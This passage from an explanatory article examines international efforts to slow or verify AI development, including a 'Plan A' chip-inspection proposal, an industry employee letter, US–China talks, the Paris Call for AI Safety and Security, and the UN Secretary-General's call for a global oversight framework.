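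AI 2040: Plan A also says that inspection could hold AI back "for many years", giving governments time to develop better methods. Perhaps it could, but if either side expelled the inspectors, every chip would still be in place, and the other side would have to fall back on export controls and sabotage.

### What governments have accepted so far

Support for some kind of slowdown has grown within the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. According to Choussat and Khoja, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

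The United States and China have an official dialogue on AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. That would be a sensible start, but it is only a recommendation, and it falls far short of letting Chinese inspectors into an American datacentre.

The two governments also differ publicly on international rules. At the United Nations, the Trump administration has rejected international regulation of AI. China's top diplomat said in the summer that Beijing was "accelerating" plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, as Semafor noted in its report on Plan A.

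Other governments have gone a little further. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign it, nor did Google, the largest owner of AI chips.

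Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent overseers might want a register of chips. But as these outlets describe them, neither the Paris Call nor Guterres's appeal includes a request for any country to reduce the number of chips it has installed, and no such commitment has emerged publicly from the US–China talks.
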